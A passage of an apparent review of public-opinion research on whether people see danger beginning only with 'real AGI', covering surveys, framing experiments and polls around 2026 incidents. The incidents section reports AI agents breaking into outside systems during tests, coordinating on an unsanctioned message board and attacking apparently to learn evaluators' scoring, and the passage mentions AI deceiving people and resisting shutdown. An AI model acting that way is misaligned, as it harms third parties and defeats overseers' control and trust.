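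Respondents also rated possible reasons for and against developing each kind. Between 61 and 66 percent called each risk of Superhuman AI a good reason not to develop it, only slightly more than the 59 to 64 percent for Expert-level AI. Respondents found the benefits of Superhuman AI less attractive. Curing diseases was a good reason to develop Expert-level AI for 83 percent, but ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop Superhuman AI for only 58 percent. Doubts about its benefits may therefore explain the greater opposition to Superhuman AI as much as fear does. However, the lists of reasons differed, and the questions may have confused people, since 23 percent called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason not to develop the technology.

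A bigger limitation is that the survey didn't include the same question about the AI people use now. The "real AGI" boundary would lie between today's models and Expert-level AI, and both kinds of AI in the survey are past it. The 56 percent who objected to Expert-level AI may object just as much to the next version of ChatGPT.

An older survey comes closer to the right comparison. *High-level machine intelligence* is a chapter of a 2019 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that surveyed 2,000 Americans for it. The researchers asked people how much they supported developing AI, and how much they supported developing machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Average support for developing these machines was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale, with 31 percent in favor and 27 percent opposed.

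So people were slightly less favourable towards something close to AGI than towards AI in general, and those who disliked one tended to dislike the other (a correlation of 0.61). The difference was small even though 12 percent expected the more advanced version to have an extremely bad outcome, possibly human extinction, and the median respondent gave it a 54 percent chance of existing by 2028. But ChatGPT didn't exist then, and "AI" meant products such as voice assistants, so the difference could be larger or smaller today.

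### What people know about current AI

Bryson Gillette also tested whether people knew what AI could already do. Respondents said when they thought AI would be able to do each task on a list, choosing from options that ranged from "already can" to "never", and received a score out of 16. Most recognised that AI could recommend films and translate, and that it couldn't feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half knew that it could deceive people, and fewer knew that it could act to prevent its own shutdown. Twenty-four percent of respondents scored 12 or more, and 15 percent scored 7 or less.

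High scorers worried more than low scorers, which is the opposite of what the deficit model predicts. They were more likely to oppose Superhuman AI under current conditions (72 percent versus 49 percent) and to call possible extinction a good reason not to develop it (79 percent versus 48 percent).

Under the "real AGI" hypothesis, people who regard current AI as a mere tool should draw the sharpest line between kinds of AI. Bryson Gillette's figures suggest the opposite, because the people who know most about today's systems seem to distinguish most between Expert-level and Superhuman AI. Opposition is higher for Superhuman AI by 11 points among high scorers, 6 among moderate scorers and 4 among low scorers. The 11-point difference depends on correcting an apparent misprint. Bryson Gillette gives high scorers' opposition to Expert-level AI as 71 percent, but the shares in that column then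 add up to 109 percent. A figure of 61 percent would fit both the column and the overall result.

But quiz scores reflect attitudes toward AI as well as knowledge. Anyone inclined to distrust AI would say that it already deceives people and resists shutdown, and would earn two points. High scorers were also older and better educated, so the quiz can't show that learning about AI made them worry.

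People who merely said they knew a lot had different views. Among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46 percent supported unrestricted development, as did 52 percent of people who worked in AI or machine learning and 39 percent of those with low quiz scores. Confidence evidently differs from knowledge, and a survey that asks people to rate their own knowledge partly measures enthusiasm.

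### Autonomy and sentience tested separately

Real and fictional descriptions of advanced AI usually combine ability, independence and feelings, so a survey can't show which of them alarms people. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that separated independence from feelings, with 2,702 American adults on Prolific. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that did the same tasks throughout: doing calculations, solving problems, and looking up and summarising information.

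In the first experiment, some participants read that Corion acted completely independently. When a breeze cooled the room, for example, Corion turned itself on and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations. Others read that Corion stayed off until someone turned it on. The independent version raised people's ratings of the harm AI might do by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

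The second experiment varied sentience instead, with a Corion that felt either intense pleasure at the breeze or nothing. Sentience raised perceived harm by a similar amount. But people also rated the sentient Corion about 37 points higher for autonomy on a 100-point scale, although nobody had mentioned independence. They may have found it threatening because they assumed a machine with feelings would also have a will of its own.

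The remaining experiments checked this by telling every participant both whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient, covering all four combinations. Autonomy again raised perceived harm, whether or not Corion was sentient, while sentience made no difference. This fits the idea that sentience had seemed threatening mainly because it implied autonomy, although Pauketat and colleagues note that opinion may also have changed after ChatGPT appeared.

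Autonomy had a consistent but very small effect on perceived harm. It accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in the third experiment and 0.3 percent in the fourth, where the result was only just statistically significant even with 1,451 participants. It didn't make people more likely to support bans on advanced AI in any experiment.

These experiments probably understate how much autonomy matters. The harm questions were about robots and AI in general, for instance whether they might harm future generations. A participant could find the independent Corion very worrying and still see no reason to change their mind about AI as a whole. In addition, the participants came from Prolific, where Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis found less concern about AI than in their more representative sample.

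People can also credit AI with humanlike abilities without seeing a mind behind them. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 American adults in April 2026 and found that they readily called current AI agents socially intelligent. They based this mainly on how the agents behaved, not on a belief that the agents had intentions. By contrast, most people in Dreksler and colleagues' survey assumed that the abilities of judges and therapists require an inner life.

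### Superintelligence among other worries

Superintelligence ranks low among people's concerns about AI, which suggests they don't think serious danger begins with it. Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes an October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned". Misinformation came first, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. Handing over more and more control to AI came seventh. Superintelligence came thirteenth, just below people secretly using AI for things like school assignments, and the suffering of AI systems came last.

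Superintelligence ranked low, but its average rating was still above "somewhat concerned", and many of the concerns in the middle were too close for their order to be reliable. The ratings also combine how bad something would be with how likely it seems, so people could consider superintelligence the worst danger on the list and still rate it low because it seems unlikely. Even so, the result resembles the German survey, in which the public gave its highest risk ratings to crime, surveillance and other human uses of AI.

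People in the study who worried about superintelligence also tended to worry about scams and job losses. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation in answers. Some of this must come from people who choose high or low numbers for everything, but it looks more like general unease about AI than fear of a future machine among people who consider today's tools harmless.

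Half the participants saw only a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the others also read a longer explanation with examples. For superintelligence, the second group was asked to imagine a billion AIs, each smarter than the smartest humans, and read an argument that nobody knows how to design AI that can be perfectly controlled. Their average concern across the 16 items was only 0.14 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People's lack of alarm about superintelligence therefore doesn't seem to come simply from not knowing what it is.

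### Where the boundary might be

The direct evidence that the public treats AGI as a boundary is weak. People don't agree on what the term means, and many think AGI already exists. Their views of AI in general and high-level machine intelligence differed only a little, as did their views of Expert-level and Superhuman AI. Many people clearly dislike very advanced AI, but the evidence doesn't show that their concern rises sharply at some point.

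If there is a boundary, it is most likely autonomy. In the Corion experiments, autonomy was the only quality that raised perceived harm every time, though the effect was small. Sentience affects what people think a machine can do and how they think others should treat it, but its link with danger seems to depend partly on people assuming that a sentient machine is also autonomous. No experiment has varied generality to test whether people become alarmed when AI can do everything, rather than when it does one dangerous thing well. If the boundary is autonomy, the kind of AI people fear is already arriving, since companies sell agents that work for hours without supervision.

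*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) explains why ordinary opinion surveys can't settle what kind of AI people have in mind. Its survey directed respondents' attention to existing AI, but they may still have been thinking of autonomous general intelligence when they expressed concern about AI making decisions. The paper suggests varying the definition of AI given to respondents.

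For its 2019 report, GovAI gave each person one of four terms, "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", and asked which of ten technologies used it. The term affected people's answers for nine of the ten, including Google Search and driverless cars. In a separate experiment, however, people were about equally likely to agree that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" needed careful management.

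A decisive study would start with an accurate description of a current model and change one thing at a time. Some participants would read that the model was slightly better at finding software flaws, and others that it was much better. The researchers would also vary whether it could do one kind of work or nearly all kinds, whether it acted without instructions, whether it had feelings, and whether the text called it AGI. Participants would then rate how dangerous the described system was, rather than AI in general. They would have to include both AI researchers and members of the public, because if both groups draw the line between safe and dangerous systems in the same place, that line can't explain why they disagree.

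The study would need to be large because autonomy's effect in the fourth Corion experiment was about a tenth of a standard deviation. Detecting an effect that small usually takes around 1,600 people on each side of a comparison. Since every participant would count towards every comparison, about 3,200 members of the public could be enough. An existing survey could include the questions, such as AIMS, which the Sentience Institute ran again in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*).

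The hypothesis would be supported only if generality, autonomy or the AGI label sharply raised the public's ratings, and the researchers' ratings rose steadily as the model got better at finding flaws.

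## Experiments on how people respond to warnings

Several research teams have given people warnings about AI and measured the effects, but none tested a warning about one more small improvement in AI. Reading a few pages or a news article can make people see AI as more dangerous, while a forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon has little effect by itself.

A poll can show that people who expect AGI soon worry more about it, but not that the expectation causes the worry. People who already fear AI may read more about it and come to expect AGI sooner. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who reads a warning, so the two groups should be alike on average in age, politics and fear of technology. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the warning probably caused the difference.

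*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey, with no comparison group, from a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the case that AI could cause human extinction, then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Of the 89 people who answered the same questions before and after, 33 percent raised their estimate of the risk, 61 percent kept it and 7 percent lowered it. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

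Persuasion may well explain this. But the comparison leaves out about half the audience, Kestin and Soares wrote the paper themselves, and anyone who has just heard an hour of argument knows which answer the speaker hopes for. A randomly chosen group that heard a different talk would have shown how much people's answers change just from being asked the same question twice. It wouldn't have removed the wish to please the speaker, which can affect randomized experiments too.

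### A date for powerful AI

If people ignore warnings because they think dangerous AI is far off, a forecast that it is close should worry them. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a similar idea on 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that "transformative AI" would threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group got no date. In the texts, experts predicted that machines could replace workers from software engineers to nurses, UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and rated their worry and their support for policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

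Together, the three texts made people modestly more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but they had no effect on policy preferences. In general, earlier dates didn't make people more concerned than later ones, and only the 2060 group was significantly more worried about job loss than the group that got no date. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable. The 2060 date may also have had no special effect, because two groups can give almost the same answers and still fall on opposite sides of the cut-off for statistical significance.

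If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. Groups that large would usually be enough to detect a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of the date but probably not a large one.

These results count against the idea that people stay calm only because the threat seems far off, provided that readers believed the dates. Readers' forecasts of when jobs would disappear barely changed, so the experiment may mainly show that a short text can't convince people that AI will take their jobs within two years. They had good reason to doubt it, since AI has still had no large effect on employment. Menon and Zhang also asked only about job losses, and a nearer date might matter more for the risk of machines escaping human control.

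### One sentence, one article, eight pages

Very short warnings about AI seem to have little effect on support for developing it. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave some people in a national American survey one sentence about AI's dangers, including the end of humanity, and gave others one about its benefits. Some respondents also saw pictures, including frightening AIs from films. Support for developing AI was 55 percent among those who read about dangers, 59 percent among those who read about benefits and 58 percent among those who read neither.

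A larger experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, involved 3,165 Americans in May 2024 and used mock news articles of just over 400 words. One article described AI's risks to jobs, health care, public safety, education and daily life, and another covered the same topics hopefully. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales.

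| Change compared with the control group, in points | Alarming article | Hopeful article |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect of AI on jobs, health, safety, education and quality of life | −0.80 | +0.40 |
| Belief that AI's benefits outweigh its risks | −0.67 | +0.24 |
| Support for federal regulation | +0.21 | No clear change |
| Agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | +0.31 | No clear change |

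The alarming article changed what people expected from AI at least twice as much as the hopeful one did. It changed their support for regulation much less, so people can become considerably more pessimistic about AI without changing their views on policy much.

The comparison is imperfect because the control group may have kept more careless people. The survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The article also listed so many harms that we can't tell which of them caused the alarm. But the harms were things like surveillance, mistakes and pupils who never learn to write, none of which requires AGI, so the alarm counts against the "real AGI" hypothesis.

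Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used much longer texts. They recruited Americans on Prolific between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Four groups read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either language models or systems that recommend films and products. For each technology, one version used humanlike language, such as saying that models "think", and the other avoided it. A fifth group, of 97 people, read published articles about catastrophic risks, including a passage comparing AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons.

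Humanlike wording made little or no difference to people's views on losing control of AI, on whether it would replace workers or on its effect on society. The articles about catastrophe changed people's views substantially, and their readers also began to use more humanlike language when they described a chatbot in their own words. Fear of AI may therefore partly explain why people describe it as if it had a mind, whereas mind perception theory suggests that seeing a mind in AI leads people to fear it. Readers may also have copied the language of the articles, which the researchers left unchanged.

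None of these experiments varied the length of the same warning, so they don't prove that longer texts work better. Hou and colleagues' participants also received $16.50 and spent an average of 38 minutes on the task, and few people read about AI that attentively in ordinary life.

### Extinction and present harms

Some critics argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments run between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 participants through Prolific, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

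Hoes and Gilardi showed three groups of participants five headlines each, with their opening lines. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms and the third about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ only in content. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

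The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The one notable sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where those who read them rated the impact of such harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was of borderline significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher among those who read the headlines, a difference that could easily be chance.

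People therefore became more worried about extinction without clearly becoming less worried about anything else. There is no consistent evidence that stories about a dangerous future machine made today's AI look safer by comparison, as they might have if participants divided AI into harmless tools and that future machine. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is hard to understand if they were imagining human extinction. The German public's answers about extinction were similarly hard to take at face value.

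People can worry about two risks at once more easily than institutions can work on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether extinction warnings affect funding and regulators' attention. A ministry with a single AI team may have to choose between studying biased hiring software and studying loss of control over AI, whatever voters think.

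### Which warnings would make people act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for warnings that would get people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a politician. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving everything a high rating. A message picked as most compelling and least compelling equally often scores about zero.

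Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk had the lowest average. In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract describes it as the weakest theme in every group.

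Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could change the theme's average a lot. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero. The messages about children all did about equally well, so that result depends less on wording.

The method ranks messages only against one another. The extinction warning's last place could mean that people would ignore it, or that it would move them less than the other messages would. The study had no comparison group that saw no messages, and participants did not have to sign anything. Being persuaded to act is also different from believing a claim. A parent could think AI might end civilisation and still be quicker to sign a petition about chatbots that befriend children. The winning theme also had a drawback. People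 in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for public involvement in AI policy, and their paper recommends a campaign strategy. They take existential risk seriously themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. They say it failed because people are reluctant to think about death, underestimate exponential growth and lack personal experience to relate the risk to. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

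The strategy is also meant to address AI's low salience, which means that people rank it low among the issues they care about even if they say it worries them when asked. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, but 60 percent were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should present AI as part of problems people already care about.

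Newer surveys partly support this. Futurion (2026) found that people in Sweden named war and terrorism, and crime and violence, as the biggest problems in society, and expected AI to make both worse. AI itself may also have become a more prominent concern. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. But the poll covered different countries from the Seismic survey and asked about the future, so it can't show how much opinion has changed since then.

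### Why some people reject the extinction statement

In May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it. A survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities then asked 1,101 new participants on Prolific whether they agreed and why, and analysed the comments of the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason.

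| Reason for disagreeing | Share | A participant's words |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | "currently it's just taking information and rewriting it" |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
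| AI lacks the intelligence, feelings or independence to do harm | 5.0% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |

The "not yet" answers resemble the attitude in the "real AGI" hypothesis. One person couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably and concluded that the danger wasn't close. Rethink Priorities notes that many people saw no need to prioritise AI because it can't cause extinction now, but didn't explain why it couldn't become capable of this soon or why there would be time to respond. Someone who reasons like this would dismiss each new model until one was obviously dangerous.

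But only about 74 people, roughly 7 percent of all participants, gave this reason. Even if nobody gave both reasons, adding those who thought AI lacked the necessary mind or independence brings the figure to about 8 percent. The true share could be higher, because some people who agreed with the statement may also think that only future AI is dangerous and want to prepare for it. People also don't always know why they hold an opinion, and may make up a reason when asked.

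The most common objection was partly about the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics. Many people also mentioned climate change, which wasn't in the statement. Younger participants were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43 percent versus 28 percent). Some of them might well support rules for AI if they weren't asked to rank it alongside nuclear war.

### Gradual change and visible milestones

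People may overlook gains in AI because they are gradual. Climate researchers have a similar problem, since each slightly warmer winter soon seems normal. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested whether a different kind of graph would help. They describe the work in *Informing the Boiling Frog* (Springer Nature Communities), and *Graphs that make the frog jump* (SciComm Bites) gives the figures.

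In the first experiment, 766 Americans read about a fictional town where people traditionally skated on a lake in winter. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each winter. The team made the trend equally strong in both. People who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. A second experiment, with 235 people and data from real lakes, gave averages of 7.8 and 6.7.

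A third experiment, with 392 participants, suggests why. Of those who saw the lake graph, 73 percent thought there was a point at which the pattern clearly changed, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. The underlying change was gradual, so the yes-or-no data seems to have made it look sudden.

Suppose one group sees a graph of AI models' hacking scores, which rise by a few points with each model, and another group sees which models broke into a particular test network. If the climate result carries over to AI, the second group will be more alarmed by the same progress. People's indifference to small gains would then come partly from how those gains are presented rather than from a belief that only AGI is dangerous.

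The lake result may not carry over fully to AI. A frozen lake is easier to picture than an average temperature, and the loss of skating is sad, so the yes-or-no format may not explain the whole difference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that emotional connection and reduced mental effort could also play a role. Most people consider warmer winters a bad sign, but many would see a new AI milestone as an achievement. It is also easier to agree on whether a lake has frozen than on whether an AI has reached a hacking milestone, which depends on the network the testers choose. Finally, the experiments measured how much change people perceived, not whether they wanted action.

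No published experiment appears to have presented the same AI progress to some people as a series of small steps and to others as a milestone. The nearest evidence comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which describes focus groups that the research firm held with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In the first round, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to support its warning about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

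For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a recent incident in which OpenAI's AI escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture in the first round now seemed plausible. Engagious didn't randomly assign participants to the scripts, and the scripts differed in other ways, so the incident may not fully explain the change. But like the frozen lake, a break-in either happened or it didn't. Participants in the first round had supported all six policies Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

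## Polls before and after the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, existing AI systems, none of them announced as AGI, broke into real companies' computers during tests. If the "real AGI" hypothesis is right, this news should have barely changed public concern, because people would have seen the systems as malfunctioning tools. If people think danger grows with ability, concern should have risen. Pollsters surveyed Americans before and after these events, but they repeated hardly any questions in the same words, so the polls provide only a rough test of the hypothesis.

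### The incidents

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluators scored them. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

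Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

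Existing systems did the damage in these incidents. Someone who fears autonomous machines could see the incidents as the beginning of what they fear, while someone who thinks danger depends on how a system is used could blame the companies for running careless tests.

### Questions with the same wording

Only one of the repeated questions has comparable figures from shortly before and after the incidents. In telephone polls of Americans, Quinnipiac University asks whether, "when it comes to your day-to-day life", AI will "do more good than harm or do more harm than good". In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, 55 percent expected more harm and 34 percent more good. In the 30 September release of the same name, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the figures were 53 and 34 percent.

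The March poll had 1,397 respondents and a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll had a similar margin, the margin of error for the difference between the two polls is about 4.7 points (3.3 × √2). The true change in pessimism was therefore probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3, and a large rise is very unlikely.

The large rise came earlier. In April 2025, only 44 percent had expected more harm, according to trend figures from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Between then and March 2026, the share who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent, and the share who thought the people leading AI development didn't represent their interests rose from 37 to 47 percent.

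Americans also used AI more over those 11 months. The share who had used it to research a topic, for example, rose from 37 to 51 percent. This is some evidence against the idea that finding AI useful makes people see it as safer, although the people who used it more may not be the ones who became more pessimistic.

Two other repeated questions help show the longer trend. Pew Research Center (2026) asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. Its latest survey ended on 28 June, and the Hugging Face break-in happened in July. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup published its latest figures in late July, so it probably did most or all of the interviews before the break-in was widely known.

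| Answer | 2025 | 2026, before the incidents | 2026, after the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 50% | 52% | – |
| More harm than good (Gallup) | 31% | 39% (probably before) | – |

It isn't clear why Pew's figure barely changed while the other two rose. Part of Quinnipiac's increase came from people forming an opinion, since the share without one fell from 18 to 11 percent while the share expecting more good fell only from 38 to 34 percent. Pew also asks about feelings, whereas Quinnipiac and Gallup ask about effects. People who had been uneasy about AI for years may have started to expect particular harms, such as job losses. Nearly eight in ten people in the Gallup survey expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, according to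 Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

The trend also depends on the starting year. In 2023, 40 percent of Americans told Gallup that AI did more harm than good. That share fell by nine points by 2025 even though models improved enormously, which is hard to explain if public concern follows AI's abilities. It then rose by eight points in a year, back to about the 2023 level, though there was no agreement that AGI had arrived. If concern barely changes before AGI arrives, that rise is also hard to explain.

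Quinnipiac's nearly unchanged figure after the incidents only weakly supports the "real AGI" hypothesis. A break-in at a platform for software developers needn't change what anyone expects from AI in their daily life. Many people also may not have known about the break-in, since most participants in Engagious' focus groups didn't.

### Future AI and human survival

In September, Quinnipiac also asked about future AI, and the answers were much more alarming. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 35 percent were somewhat concerned, for a total of 73 percent. Quinnipiac's March release did not include this question, so these polls don't show whether the figure had risen. In March, 80 percent were concerned about AI in general, but that figure is not comparable to the 73 percent because the questions covered different things.

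In the answers to the two September questions, 73 percent of adults were concerned about survival and 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, so at least 20 percent must have had the first worry without the second. The "real AGI" hypothesis predicts roughly this combination, because it holds that people fear a future machine but tolerate the AI they have now. But these people may not see the two as different kinds of thing. They may expect AI to keep getting more powerful, or think that something can be useful to them every day and still carry a small risk of catastrophe.

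A Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in September asked about extinction differently. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about two thirds thought there was at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while 22 percent thought the risk was very small or zero. "Terrified" is too strong for most of these answers. Someone who answered "moderate" could mean 50 percent, or 5 percent, which was the median estimate among AI researchers in 2023. But 17 percent of respondents were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, which would be an extreme view among researchers.

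According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026. The share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44 percent. Because the two measurements are three years apart, most of the rise among liberals could have come before the summer of 2026.

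Democrats were already much more likely than Republicans to be very worried about AI before any of the incidents. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49 percent of Democrats were very concerned about it, compared with 28 percent of Republicans. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. The polls worded their questions differently, so the small increases mean little. People may be taking their views on AI partly from politicians they trust, or judging it by their broader values, as cultural theory suggests.

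### People misusing AI and AI acting alone

Quinnipiac asked in September which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI and 33 percent chose autonomous agents, while most of the rest gave no opinion. The poll followed a summer in which the best-known incidents involved AI agents acting without permission.

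The larger group's answer fits the view that danger depends on use. On that view, a current model could be dangerous, because a criminal or a government doesn't need AGI to do harm. The 33 percent are closer to the view that danger begins with a new kind of system, but they may not hold it. Autonomous agents already exist, so someone who chose that answer could be worried about the next version of a coding agent. Judging by this question, probably well below a third of Americans mainly fear a new kind of machine that doesn't exist yet.

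Not all of the 73 percent of adults who were concerned about human survival were thinking of a machine takeover. Only 33 percent of adults were more worried about autonomous agents, so at least 40 percent were concerned about survival but didn't choose those agents as the greater danger. Some may have imagined people using AI to build a weapon or start a war.

The question forced a choice, so the 52 percent may also worry about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The two polls are compatible if many people worry about both dangers but more about people misusing AI. The German public had likewise rated criminal misuse as a greater risk than losing control of AI.

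### The pace of development

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, conducted it between 24 and 28 September. 64 percent chose "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow", according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

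Large majorities had already said much the same before the incidents. In February, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In May, a YouGov poll for the Economist put the share at 71 percent, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is...*

These two polls are not a reliable guide to whether the incidents changed public opinion. The share of respondents who said "too quickly" was 63 percent in Pew's February survey and 64 percent in AP-NORC's September poll. But 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for 99 percent of its sample. Among people who gave a view, the share was 75 percent in the Pew survey (63 out of 84) and about 65 percent in the AP-NORC poll. The figures could therefore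 reflect no change or a ten-point fall, depending on what the unsure respondents would have said if pressed.

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, found a lack of high-quality studies that track opinion over time, and warned that results depend heavily on wording, sample and timing. A question about the pace of AI also measures several concerns at once. Someone who answers "too fast" may be thinking of rogue agents, job losses, or schools that haven't decided how to handle AI in homework.

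### Concern and votes

None of these polls measured how important people consider dangerous AI compared with other issues. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But respondents rated each goal separately, so they did not have to choose between controlling AI and lowering food prices.

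People can be concerned about one AI risk but worry more about another. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the robots in *Terminator* in an interview with the Associated Press but said the main worry was losing work. Theusch described a line of self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night.

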